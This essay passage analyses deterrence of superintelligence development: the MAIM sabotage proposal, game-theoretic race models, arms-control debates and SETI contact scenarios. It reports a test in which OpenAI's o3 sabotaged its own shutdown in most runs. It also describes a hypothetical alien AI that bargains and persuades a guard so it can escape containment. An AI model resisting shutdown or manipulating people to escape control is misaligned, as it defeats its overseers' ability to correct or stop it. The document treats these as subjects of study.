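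The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Nobody put this in writing, according to VOA. Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control but no limits on military systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

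If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers more than the promise of 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Each country gives up little by it, since neither army has much reason to let a machine start a war, and it does not limit how capable the systems become. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

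Trump and Xi still disagreed about international rules. Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with a speech in July, in which Xi called for a "symphony of international cooperation" and warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Each position suits the country that holds it, because the country that is ahead has more to lose from sharing and the one that is behind has more to gain. In 1946 the Americans and the Soviets likewise each proposed a plan for atomic energy under which the other side would take the first risk.

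### Competition and cooperation

Alarming news about AI has led to both competition and cooperation, but governments have backed competition much more forcefully. They enforce chip controls through licences and penalties. The cooperative steps are declarations, meetings and a channel for reporting incidents, any of which a government can abandon with few consequences.

Governments' responses also seem to depend on what the news is about. Trump responded to DeepSeek, a rival's success, by talking about winning. After the intrusions, which pointed to a danger both countries share, the two governments agreed to a dialogue within three months. Two cases are not much evidence, especially since the countries had already held talks in 2024 and their relations had improved for other reasons, including trade. Clayton's remark also shows that the intrusions did not make Washington less determined to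 lead.

Non-binding talks can still be useful, as Baliga and Sjöström's model showed, but only between governments that would rather both hold back than be the only one armed. The dialogue's value depends on whether Washington and Beijing want superintelligence for its own sake or mainly fear that the other will get it first. Trump's statements suggest that he wants to be first in any case. Xi's suggest that he would accept common rules, though he has made them while China is behind.

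### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who made the discovery?** Private companies did, and they were outsiders to government weapons programmes. They are less detached than the physicists of 1939, because they lobby the governments that react to their news.

2. **Which governments learned of it, and when?** All of them, usually within days. The intrusions of 2026 took longer, since the companies had to notice and investigate them first.

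3. **What did it prove?** AlphaGo and ChatGPT proved that particular abilities were feasible. DeepSeek also supplied much of the method and showed that a Chinese company was close behind. The intrusions showed that developers could lose control of their systems. None of them proved that superintelligence is possible.

4. **Did governments answer the discovery or a rival?** China's plan of 2017 and its chatbot rules mostly answered the technology. The American chip controls answered a rival, and the first of them came before ChatGPT. The belief that China is racing to superintelligence has little public evidence behind it so far.

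5. **Did deterrence stop states from building the technology, from using it, or from neither?** From neither, up to November 2026. American chip controls slow China down by denial but have not persuaded it to stop, and the understanding in Shenzhen about human control rests on an unwritten promise without a threat behind it.

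## Proposals to deter the development of superintelligence

As of November 2026, no government seems to have threatened to attack a rival's AI research. Some analysts expect such threats and think they could make the world safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that prospect should stop it from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, when the paper was published.

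### The argument in three steps

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the proposal as an argument with three premises. The paper assumes that the United States leads in AI and that China feels threatened.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development badly enough to delay it by at least six months.
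3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

It follows that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. Delaney thinks the first premise is about 70 per cent likely and each of the others about 60 per cent likely, given the ones before it. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole chain. The argument also works with the roles reversed. Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China because Russia cannot compete in AI.

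These numbers are guesses. They also measure something slightly different from deterrence, because Delaney's second premise requires a successful attack. The 25 per cent therefore leaves out the case in which Washington believes the threat and never starts developing superintelligence, so no attack is needed.

According to Delaney, whether such a standoff would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help researchers make AI safe, and whether one prefers a future that the United States shares with China to one that it dominates.

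### From espionage to missiles

Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, to find out how far its rival had got, then move on to cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of new models. It might then hire local criminals to cut cables or damage power lines, and finally fire missiles at data centres and power stations. Delaney's list also includes assassinating researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to damage electronics over a wide area with its electromagnetic pulse. Starting with the mildest steps gives both sides time to negotiate.

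Nuclear deterrence mainly stops states from using weapons they already have, by threatening retaliation. MAIM is meant to deter states from developing superintelligence, mostly by denial, which means convincing them that the attempt would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Since the attacker acts before its rival has superintelligence, it doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike, and it doesn't have to admit responsibility. Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to last only some years, until states can verify what their rivals are doing.

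The comparison with Iran is not very encouraging, because only Syria's programme seems to have ended for good after an attack. Denial also has a weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a state might as well try.

In the model from the first section, sabotage has to ruin more than four projects in five to deter a state that is certain of the technology and of its rival. If the state believes that sabotage will also stop its rival, just over three in five is enough. So the threat needs to be mutual, or at least look mutual to the state it is meant to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that races anyway would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions.

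### Objections and replies

**Rivals may not see the project in time.** A breakthrough in software needs no new buildings, and one critic, David Abecassis, thinks AI systems that improve themselves could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that self-improvement would take months or years in most projections, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that the largest data centres are hard to hide. Their answer is convincing that rivals could find the data centres, but less convincing that they could learn what was happening inside. In 1949, American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but was still wrong by years about when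 it would be ready.

**No clear line marks when to act.** A country could add computing power so gradually that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. However, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI programs already do a crucial part of the engineering, so a government would have to judge when they had begun to do all of it.

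Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The example supports their claim less than it seems to, since everyone would notice if a cyberattack took down the power grid. Delaney makes the better point that a rival can learn from mild sabotage itself which activities are unacceptable.

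**The United States might protect its AI computing by spreading training over many sites or putting data centres underground.** The RAND essay adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Supporters of the proposal answer that AI computing is now highly concentrated, that data centres on this scale give off too much heat to bury easily, and that the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. Protection would also take time and money, which might let the rival catch up. The reply is fairly strong for the next few years, but it gets weaker if the threat of attack persuades companies to disperse their computing.

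Destroying a data centre does not destroy what its owner has learned, because the company can store copies of a trained model elsewhere and its staff will remember how they made it. The copies still need chips to run on, so an attack on the hardware could cause a long delay. Delaney suggests that China could also plant malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so. If the Americans could not rule out sabotage, they might hesitate to trust any copy with military work.

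**A strike may start a war.** China may expect fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil, probably correctly. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states can fail to reach a settlement. Each state may hide its capabilities and resolve, or neither may trust the other to keep its promise.

Delaney thinks the second problem is more serious here. The United States could promise never to use superintelligence against China, but once it had the technology, nobody could hold it to that promise. He suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts it would limit itself this way.

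Hendrycks and Khoja accept that there is a danger of war but blame it on the race. They argue that states would be tempted to attack a rival's project even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make this less chaotic. They also deny that sabotage is aggression. They regard it as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the aggressive act. But the state under attack would also claim to be defending itself, which is the security dilemma again.

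Advice meant to avoid war can also conflict with other goals. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want companies to build data centres far from cities, so that sabotage kills fewer people, and to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and don't need to use missiles. But weaker security would also help terrorists, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep capable AI away from them.

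**A state may doubt that superintelligence is near.** Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to it. Chinese leaders may also expect to copy any American advance within months. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to monitor a rival's technology, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that the leading AI companies are wrong. This explains why China would spy on a data centre, but a government would need much firmer beliefs to bomb one.

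Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks prolonged uncertainty about how close the technology is makes miscalculation more likely, so faster development could improve stability (in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Faster development would also leave less time for safety research and diplomacy.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

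Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that a country behind in AI could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If he is right, the first premise of MAIM is doubtful. Delaney argues that disarming a nuclear power would be hard, partly because it can keep its launch systems off any network a hacker could reach. Even if swarms of tiny drones jammed most of its missile launchers, dozens of warheads might survive, and the attacker would have to find them all before the target noticed.

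Others are less sure. Rendall and colleagues cite concerns that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through. A secret cyberattack might also disable a state's weapons without its knowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about how quickly a state with superintelligence could invent new weapons than about any particular weapon. A defence against today's threats might not last long against a rival that produces a new threat every month.

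Fearon's argument rests on physical difficulties that engineers understand, while his critics rely on inventions nobody has made. This makes his case the stronger one for the early stages of superintelligence, but it gives little reassurance about the later ones. If China's nuclear forces would survive, China has much less reason to risk a war over an American project. That makes its threats less believable, though it also has less need to make them.

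Nuclear retaliation is useless against an AI that has escaped human control. Fearon also expects AI to give more people access to weapons of mass destruction and to undermine social cohesion, and a country's missiles offer little protection against either.

### When self-interest favours a pause

Two formal studies from 2026 ask whether states or companies might hold back without anyone threatening sabotage. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has an 85 per cent chance of keeping control, while a state that pauses and wins keeps control for certain. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a loss of control costs both states *C*. A state's expected payoff is

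*w*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *w*)[*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*].

Here *w* is a state's chance of winning, and *s* and *t* are its own and its rival's safety levels, each either 0.85 or 1. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)), where *Δ* is its lead and *σ* measures how uncertain the result is. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's lead.

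Two thresholds follow. In both, *w* is the state's chance of winning when the two states make the same choice. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))(1 − *w*) − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)(1 − *w*) − 1.

For two states that are level, the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race if *C* is below | Either outcome is stable | Both pause if *C* is above |
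|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

The middle column is a stag hunt. A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes restraint easier.

The outcome is different when one state has a large lead. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and *Δ* is 0.2, so that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the other state does, and the other state races to overtake it, which reduces the leader's chance of winning to 62 per cent. If *C* is above 3.6, both pause. A leader that fears disaster may therefore slow down on its own, but this gives a less fearful rival a better chance of winning.

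In the preprint's equations, someone always wins even if both states pause, so the "pause" is a slower, completely safe race. The preprint describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations it affects only who gets there first. A pause that left some danger, or a ban that had to last indefinitely, would be harder to sustain than the pause modeled here.

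The preprint also argues that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would raise *C*. Its evidence includes the summit at Bletchley Park, new government institutes for AI safety and President Biden's order on safety tests. Trump has since revoked that order, so it is weak evidence of where American policy is heading.

### Racing and pacing under a shared hazard

The other study, by Fudenberg and Koh, adds the passage of time. Two firms can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm is level with safety research or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the risk never falls as the gap grows. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit is e^(*αA* − *βB*), where *A* is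 its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, a firm's own progress raises its profit faster than its rival's progress lowers it.

To *pace* is to advance only as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard *λ*. This is the constant risk per unit of time that would make racing from the safety line exactly as good or bad as it is under the true, changing risk. The three ranges mentioned in the first section then have exact boundaries:

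- if *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not;
- if *λ* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are stable;
- if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The first cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get if both race instead of pacing. The second is the extra growth a firm gets from racing when its rival's speed is fixed. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

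In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about restraint by setting an example. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's calculations, a leader slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Restraint is also harder to begin late. If safety has fallen too far behind, firms race even under the strategy designed for pacing, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

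When pacing and racing are both stable outcomes, two firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other cheats. This threat deters development without sabotage, and it is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

The threat works only if cheating is detected soon enough. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.75, pacing survives only if firms can hide their progress for no more than about 0.27 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.61. If firms could hide their progress forever, pacing would survive only if the hazard reached the second cutoff, and the middle range would disappear. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on models before release.

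Both studies have the same three ranges as the opening model's shared-disaster variant, but they differ from it on how much one side's restraint reduces the danger. In the opening model each builder adds 10 percentage points of risk, so a state that holds back alone cuts the danger from 20 to 10 per cent. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the danger depends only on the winner's conduct. If two evenly matched states are racing with *σ* at 0.1 and one of them pauses, the danger falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the state still racing will probably win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. These last two assumptions seem more realistic for a technology that one careless developer could lose control of, and they make restraint by one country look much less useful.

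Agreements look more promising in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms can respond to each other. In the opening model, a state compares mutual restraint with being the only one to build. In theirs, if a firm cheats and its rival responds at once, the alternative to mutual restraint is a race between them, which is less tempting. But both studies assume the two sides agree about the danger, and in the opening model one government's doubt was enough to make both build.

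### The case against AI arms control

A treaty could in principle replace these threats. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg call AI arms control a disastrous mistake in the National Institute for Public Policy's journal. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the article's middle section, which contains much of the argument about verification, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

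Their first argument is that inspectors would have no weapons to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a hacking campaign. Their second is that a treaty would restrain only countries whose courts enforce it, and they expect China to sign and then cheat. They add that a slowdown would help China because it is behind. Third, they point out that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union violated arms control agreements, and technology that the United States shared for peaceful purposes under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to American computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

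The argument about counting is stronger against a treaty that bans particular uses of AI than against one that limits large data centres, which inspectors could visit. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest inspections and chips that report their location. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires the United States to know where the chips are. They admit that smuggling and foreign cloud services weaken present controls, which is a problem both for denying China chips and for a treaty.

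Hendrycks and Khoja's example of Versailles supports a different conclusion from the one they intend. Other governments knew that Germany was cheating but lacked the will to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that this is why an agreement needs a threat of sabotage behind it.

Dodge and Hochberg also report a test in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI, but it is at least as good a reason to worry about developing advanced AI at full speed at home.

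### What would show that such deterrence works

When deterrence succeeds, nothing happens, and there are usually other possible explanations for why nothing happened. A country may not build superintelligence because it lacks chips, fears its own systems or doubts that superintelligence is possible. If American companies slowed down after Dario Amodei's appeal, for instance, their fear of losing control would explain it without any threat from China.

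The best evidence that deterrence works would come from a state that had the means to build superintelligence, believed it could, and cancelled or delayed a planned project after receiving a specific threat. The state's records would have to show that the threat was the reason. South Korea came close to this pattern in the 1970s, when it gave up a plutonium plant under American pressure. Inspectors or spies would also need to establish that the state had not replaced the project with a secret one, as Iraq did after 1981. The evidence would be stronger still if the state resumed work once it had protected its data centres, since that would suggest that their vulnerability had been holding it back.

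Milder sabotage, such as a cyberattack that ruined the training of a major model, would provide an earlier test. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the victim would open talks and accept limits. If it instead dispersed its computers, tightened secrecy and increased its budget, that would be evidence against their view.

States already use the first step, espionage. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, including technology companies. About four of the intrusions succeeded. But governments routinely spy on one another, so an American official would have had no reason to read the campaign as a warning to slow down.

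## A signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation

In 1959 two physicists calculated that radio technology had become just good enough to send and receive signals between the stars. Astronomers have since searched for radio messages, laser pulses and the waste heat of distant industry. This work, the *search for extraterrestrial intelligence* (SETI), has found nothing so far, so the case is hypothetical. It is a useful comparison because no state would have produced the signal, so unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, it would reveal nothing about a rival on Earth. Any arms race would have to come from the knowledge in the message or from what governments expected of one another.

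### The case for a war over the signal

Ken Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, and the anthropologist John Traphagan argued in 2020 that even passive listening is dangerous. Wisian summarised their paper in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020). A message might contain revolutionary science, and if only one country had it, that country might dominate the world. Unless the sender was very close, receiving the message and replying would require a large observatory with specialised staff. Wisian supposes that there are about a dozen of these, far fewer than the targets the American-led coalition attacked in Iraq. A great power might therefore think it could keep its own access and block everyone else's. He doubts that international law would restrain a government that believed its vital interests were at stake, and he thinks a protocol written by scientists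 would not matter at all.

*Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?* (Cooper and Donlin, 2022) reports that Wisian thought such a war possible rather than likely, but serious enough to plan for, and that he strongly favoured continuing the search.

His summary proposes binding treaties on first contact, which he calls a long shot, and more research on the risk. He also wants international observatories that continuously send their data to all partner countries and have staff from several countries in the chain of command. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) reports that the original paper also advised observatories to guard their perimeters, protect researchers and their families, and learn from the security of nuclear and biological weapons facilities. Sharing observatories would make a monopoly harder to obtain, but guarding them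 would mostly help whoever already controlled them.

### Nine conditions

Jason Wright is an astronomer, Chelsea Haramia a philosopher and Gabriel Swiney a lawyer. They reply that a fight for a monopoly makes sense only if nine things are true of the signal:

1. It comes from one of the nearest stars.
2. Its sender meant it to communicate something.
3. People can understand it.
4. It is rich in information.
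5. It is strong enough to carry that much information.
6. It is so weak that only the largest telescopes can detect it.
7. A few exchanges are enough to learn new physics.
8. The new physics leads to a technology that could dominate the world.
9. The technology is simple enough for people to understand and build quickly.

Wright and colleagues attach no probabilities to these nine conditions. If each had an even chance and none affected the others, all nine would hold in one case out of 512, or about 0.2 per cent. But they do affect one another, since a sender who wants to communicate will probably try to be clear and include plenty of information. If an intentional message had a 90 per cent chance of being intelligible and the same chance of being rich in information, the chance of all nine holding would rise to about 0.6 per cent.

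Other conditions are unlikely to occur together. A signal strong enough to carry a library is unlikely to be too weak for ordinary telescopes, and physics that could let someone dominate the world is unlikely to be easy. If each of these two combinations had a chance of one in 20 instead of one in four, the original 0.2 per cent would fall to 0.008 per cent. The list therefore helps to show what the danger depends on, but it is a poor way to calculate it.

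### Why a monopoly would be hard to keep

Searching for a signal is expensive because astronomers don't know where to point the telescope or which frequency to try. Once they know both, they need only a dish that follows one spot in the sky and a receiver for one narrow band. Engineers could convert some of the many dishes that now communicate with satellites, and combine several if the signal was faint. Wright and colleagues put the cost somewhere between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. The work would look like ordinary astronomy or satellite communication, so a government could hardly stop it without shutting down both.

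Wisian says in Cooper and Donlin's article that everything depends on how faint the signal is. China's FAST, the world's largest single-dish radio telescope, might detect a signal too faint for any other dish, but Wisian and Traphagan had not worked out how narrow that range of signal strengths is.

The distances also make it hard to keep a monopoly on a conversation. The nearest star is about 4 light-years away, so a reply to a question would take at least 8 years. Most of the stars that astronomers search are at least 200 light-years away, so a reply would take at least 400 years. Rivals would have plenty of time to build their own equipment. A single broadcast that contained everything, which SETI researchers call an "encyclopedia galactica", would avoid this wait because nobody would need to reply, but anyone with a suitable dish could record it while it lasted.

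The country that received the knowledge would also have to be able to use it. Medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons, even in translation, because they had neither the physics nor the industry. If a country is advanced enough to use a hint in the signal, its main rivals are probably close behind, and Wright and colleagues conclude that any monopoly would be short. But a short monopoly can be dangerous, as American talk of preventive war after 1945 showed.

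They concede that a message might give a lasting advantage in a field already close to a breakthrough, such as fusion or advanced AI. They expect governments to manage this through cooperation, as in the international fusion project ITER, whose treaty requires members to share results. ITER is a good model for fusion, which has lost most of its military interest, but not for AI, where the United States restricts which chips China can buy.

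Wright and colleagues argue that a country with alien weapons "would still be subject to nuclear deterrence". This is convincing for a bigger bomb, since existing arsenals can already destroy more than any war aim requires, but less so for a technology that could find submarines or stop missiles. Their argument therefore depends partly on their claim that such advanced devices would be far beyond anything people could soon build. Nuclear deterrence would also do little to protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally with them.

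### A mistaken belief in a monopoly

Both sides accept that a government could start a conflict because it wrongly believed a monopoly was possible. Wisian told Cooper and Donlin that the facts were "almost irrelevant", and Haramia agreed that misperception was a real worry. This risk is the strongest part of Wisian and Traphagan's case, because it does not depend on any of the nine conditions being true.

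The historical evidence suggests that such a belief is more likely to cost money than to start a war. False reports about fusion and telepathy helped to start research programmes, and the missile gap contributed to a large build-up, but none led to an attack. Destroying a great power's observatory would be an act of war, probably against a country with nuclear weapons, and a government would need to be very sure of what it would gain to take that risk. It could much more easily keep its own data secret and spy on everyone else. The danger would then grow in stages, as other governments noticed its secrecy and imagined what it was hiding.

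Civilian astronomers have not kept such secrets well. In 2019 Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search, picked up what looked like a signal from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Newspapers reported it in December 2020, before further analysis traced it to interference on Earth. A false alarm from FAST also became public in 2022. Wright sees these cases as evidence that nobody could monopolise a real signal.

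Leaks are weaker evidence about what military and intelligence programmes would do. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who helped draft the first rules for announcing a detection, told Cooper and Donlin that such a programme might pick up a signal by chance. Its officials might hide the discovery because they didn't know what to do with it or didn't want to show how well they could listen. Leaks can't show how common this secrecy would be, because outsiders don't hear about the secrets that are kept.

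Wright and colleagues also point out that a government that hid the discovery would give up enormous prestige. It could not easily have both the prestige and a monopoly on the signal, because other astronomers would believe the claim only if they could check it. To do that, they would need the signal's position and frequency, which the government would have to hide to keep its monopoly.

Posting soldiers at the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia could make matters worse, because foreign governments might conclude that it had found something, much as Flerov inferred an American bomb project from the lack of published papers on fission. Wright and colleagues want observatories to publish their raw data as soon as they can, exchange staff across borders and teach officials how easily others could receive the same signal. They still support security for the researchers themselves, who may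 well need protection from harassment.

Whether a monopoly is possible is largely an engineering question, so teaching could correct the belief that it is. Teaching would do less to ease the fear that a rival will try to get one anyway, or will make better use of a message that everyone can read.

### A message that everyone can read

Openness would prevent a fight over access, but it would also turn the message into a shared signal. A race to build something from an open message requires only six of the nine conditions. The star need not be near, the signal need not be faint, and no exchange with the sender is needed because the message is already complete. If each condition has even odds, the chance that all six hold is one in 64, or about 1.6 per cent, which is eight times the chance of a monopoly. As in the first section's model, publication could start a race that secret knowledge would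 not.

Openness still looks like the better choice. If scientists everywhere work from the same message, a government can judge from its own progress roughly how far its rivals could have got. It can also open talks before anyone has built anything. A government can do neither if it suspects that a rival has a message it cannot see.

A message might also prove only that something is feasible. Wright and colleagues imagine a message that convinces people faster-than-light travel or anti-gravity is possible. They think this might bring the breakthrough forward from the next millennium to the next few centuries, which is no reason to hurry. Such news would matter most if scientists doubted a technology was possible but could in fact build it within decades, as with the uranium bomb in 1940.

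The sender's word would not be proof, however, because the sender might lie or human readers might misunderstand the message. Astronomers would learn more from seeing a technology at work. If they found a star surrounded by artificial energy collectors, they would know that someone had built them but not how, and no government could copy them soon enough to frighten its neighbours.

### An object in the Solar System

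Wisian notes that an alien spacecraft could matter as much as a signal. Cooper and Donlin report that both sides consider this case dangerous, although Wright calls it "totally different" from the one Wisian and Traphagan describe. Many countries can listen to the same broadcast, but few could send a mission to retrieve an object, and the second to arrive might find nothing. A government that saw a rival preparing a launch would therefore have reason to hurry, or to sabotage the launch.

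The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 would help only a little. It requires states to report what they do and find in space "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves them a lot of discretion. It also opens stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits by other members, but a state could avoid these visits by taking the object to a laboratory at home. Wisian's proposal to put staff from several countries in one chain of command seems more useful here than at a telescope. If rivals ran the mission together, none could take the object without the others knowing.

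### Deterrence among the states that receive it

If everyone can read the message, deterrence among states would work much as it does now. The threat of nuclear retaliation would discourage a state from using a weapon built from alien knowledge, unless the weapon prevented retaliation. Deterring states from building the weapon would be as hard as deterring any other laboratory research. A mission to retrieve an object would be easier to deter, because rivals could see the launch and would know when to act.

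Deterrence is even less likely to work if a government hides the message. Other states cannot threaten a programme they don't know about, and a secret weapon, like tabun, would deter nobody. If rivals suspect that a government has received a message, they can demand that it share it. But a government that has received nothing cannot prove it, so rivals may threaten governments that have nothing to share as well as those hiding a message.

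### Deterring the sender

The sender of a general broadcast may not know that humans exist, and would find out from a reply. In *MAD with aliens?* (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction), Korhonen (2013) asks whether a civilisation that learned of humanity might destroy it as a precaution. He compares such a civilisation to the United States between 1945 and 1949, which could strike its rival but knew that the rival was getting closer each year to being able to strike back. As late as 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested to Eisenhower that the United States deliberately bring about a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became too numerous.

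Korhonen thinks the fear of retaliation would restrain aliens too. An attacker has to succeed almost completely, while the victim needs to land only one blow. A spacecraft weighing one tonne and moving at half the speed of light has the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half his figure for all the world's nuclear weapons. To escape punishment, the attacker must find every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking any third civilisation. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance of punishment is

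1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 per cent.

If it is only 90 per cent sure of each, the chance is 34 per cent. That is a lot by Cold War standards. Korhonen cites a study that assumed losing any ten cities would deter the United States or Russia, and calculates that the ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the population.

Distance makes the attacker's task harder. Even if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart on average. Light from the victim would take 200 years to reach the attacker, and a weapon moving at nearly the speed of light would take another 200 to arrive. An attack that reached the Earth in 2026 would be based on a view of the planet from 1626. Survivors could also rebuild the population. At 1 per cent growth a year, 5,000 people could grow back to seven billion in about 1,400 years, not the little over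 700 that Korhonen gives. Even 1,400 years is short for a civilisation that plans over such distances.

Like the calculation with nine even chances, this one wrongly treats the probabilities as independent. An attacker with excellent intelligence would be better at both finding targets and destroying them. If the attacker's four tasks all succeeded or failed together, the risk of punishment would be 5 per cent instead of 18.5.

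The delay also weakens the threat of retaliation, which might arrive centuries after the leaders who ordered the attack had died. But a civilisation that attacks because of what humans may do centuries from now presumably cares about that future, so the threat may still deter it. Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. A civilisation that has broadcast a message has revealed its position, so it is easier to retaliate against than one that kept quiet.

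The hardest objection concerns motives, since Korhonen accepts that aliens might see exterminating others as a sacred duty, might not mind losses that would horrify people, or might be invulnerable. Soviet and American leaders could study each other's history and meet in person, which would be impossible with a sender 200 light-years away. Humanity also doesn't yet have the spacecraft on which the deterrent threat depends. Korhonen gives good reasons why a cautious civilisation would not attack, but he cannot show that a particular sender is cautious. He considers sending messages fairly low-risk, partly because a suspicious listener would have to consider that they might be bait. He worries more about fast interstellar probes, which another civilisation could mistake for weapons.

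### A message that cannot be made safe

A hostile civilisation might be able to attack by sending only a message. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, observe that this would take fewer resources than sending battleships. People could print a simple picture and study it on paper, but they would need a computer for a long or compressed message, and the decompression instructions would themselves be a program written by aliens.

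Hippke and Learned imagine a message containing an artificial intelligence that offers to answer questions. The recipients run the AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled bombs ready to destroy it. But running it is pointless unless they talk to it. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power, or try to persuade a guard whose daughter is dying to help it escape. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually escape.

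That conclusion holds only if the yearly risk does not shrink too quickly. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century, but if the risk halved every year, the total would stay below 2 per cent. Hippke and Learned have shown that the risk is not zero, which is enough for their claim that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty. They still strongly encourage people to read one, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

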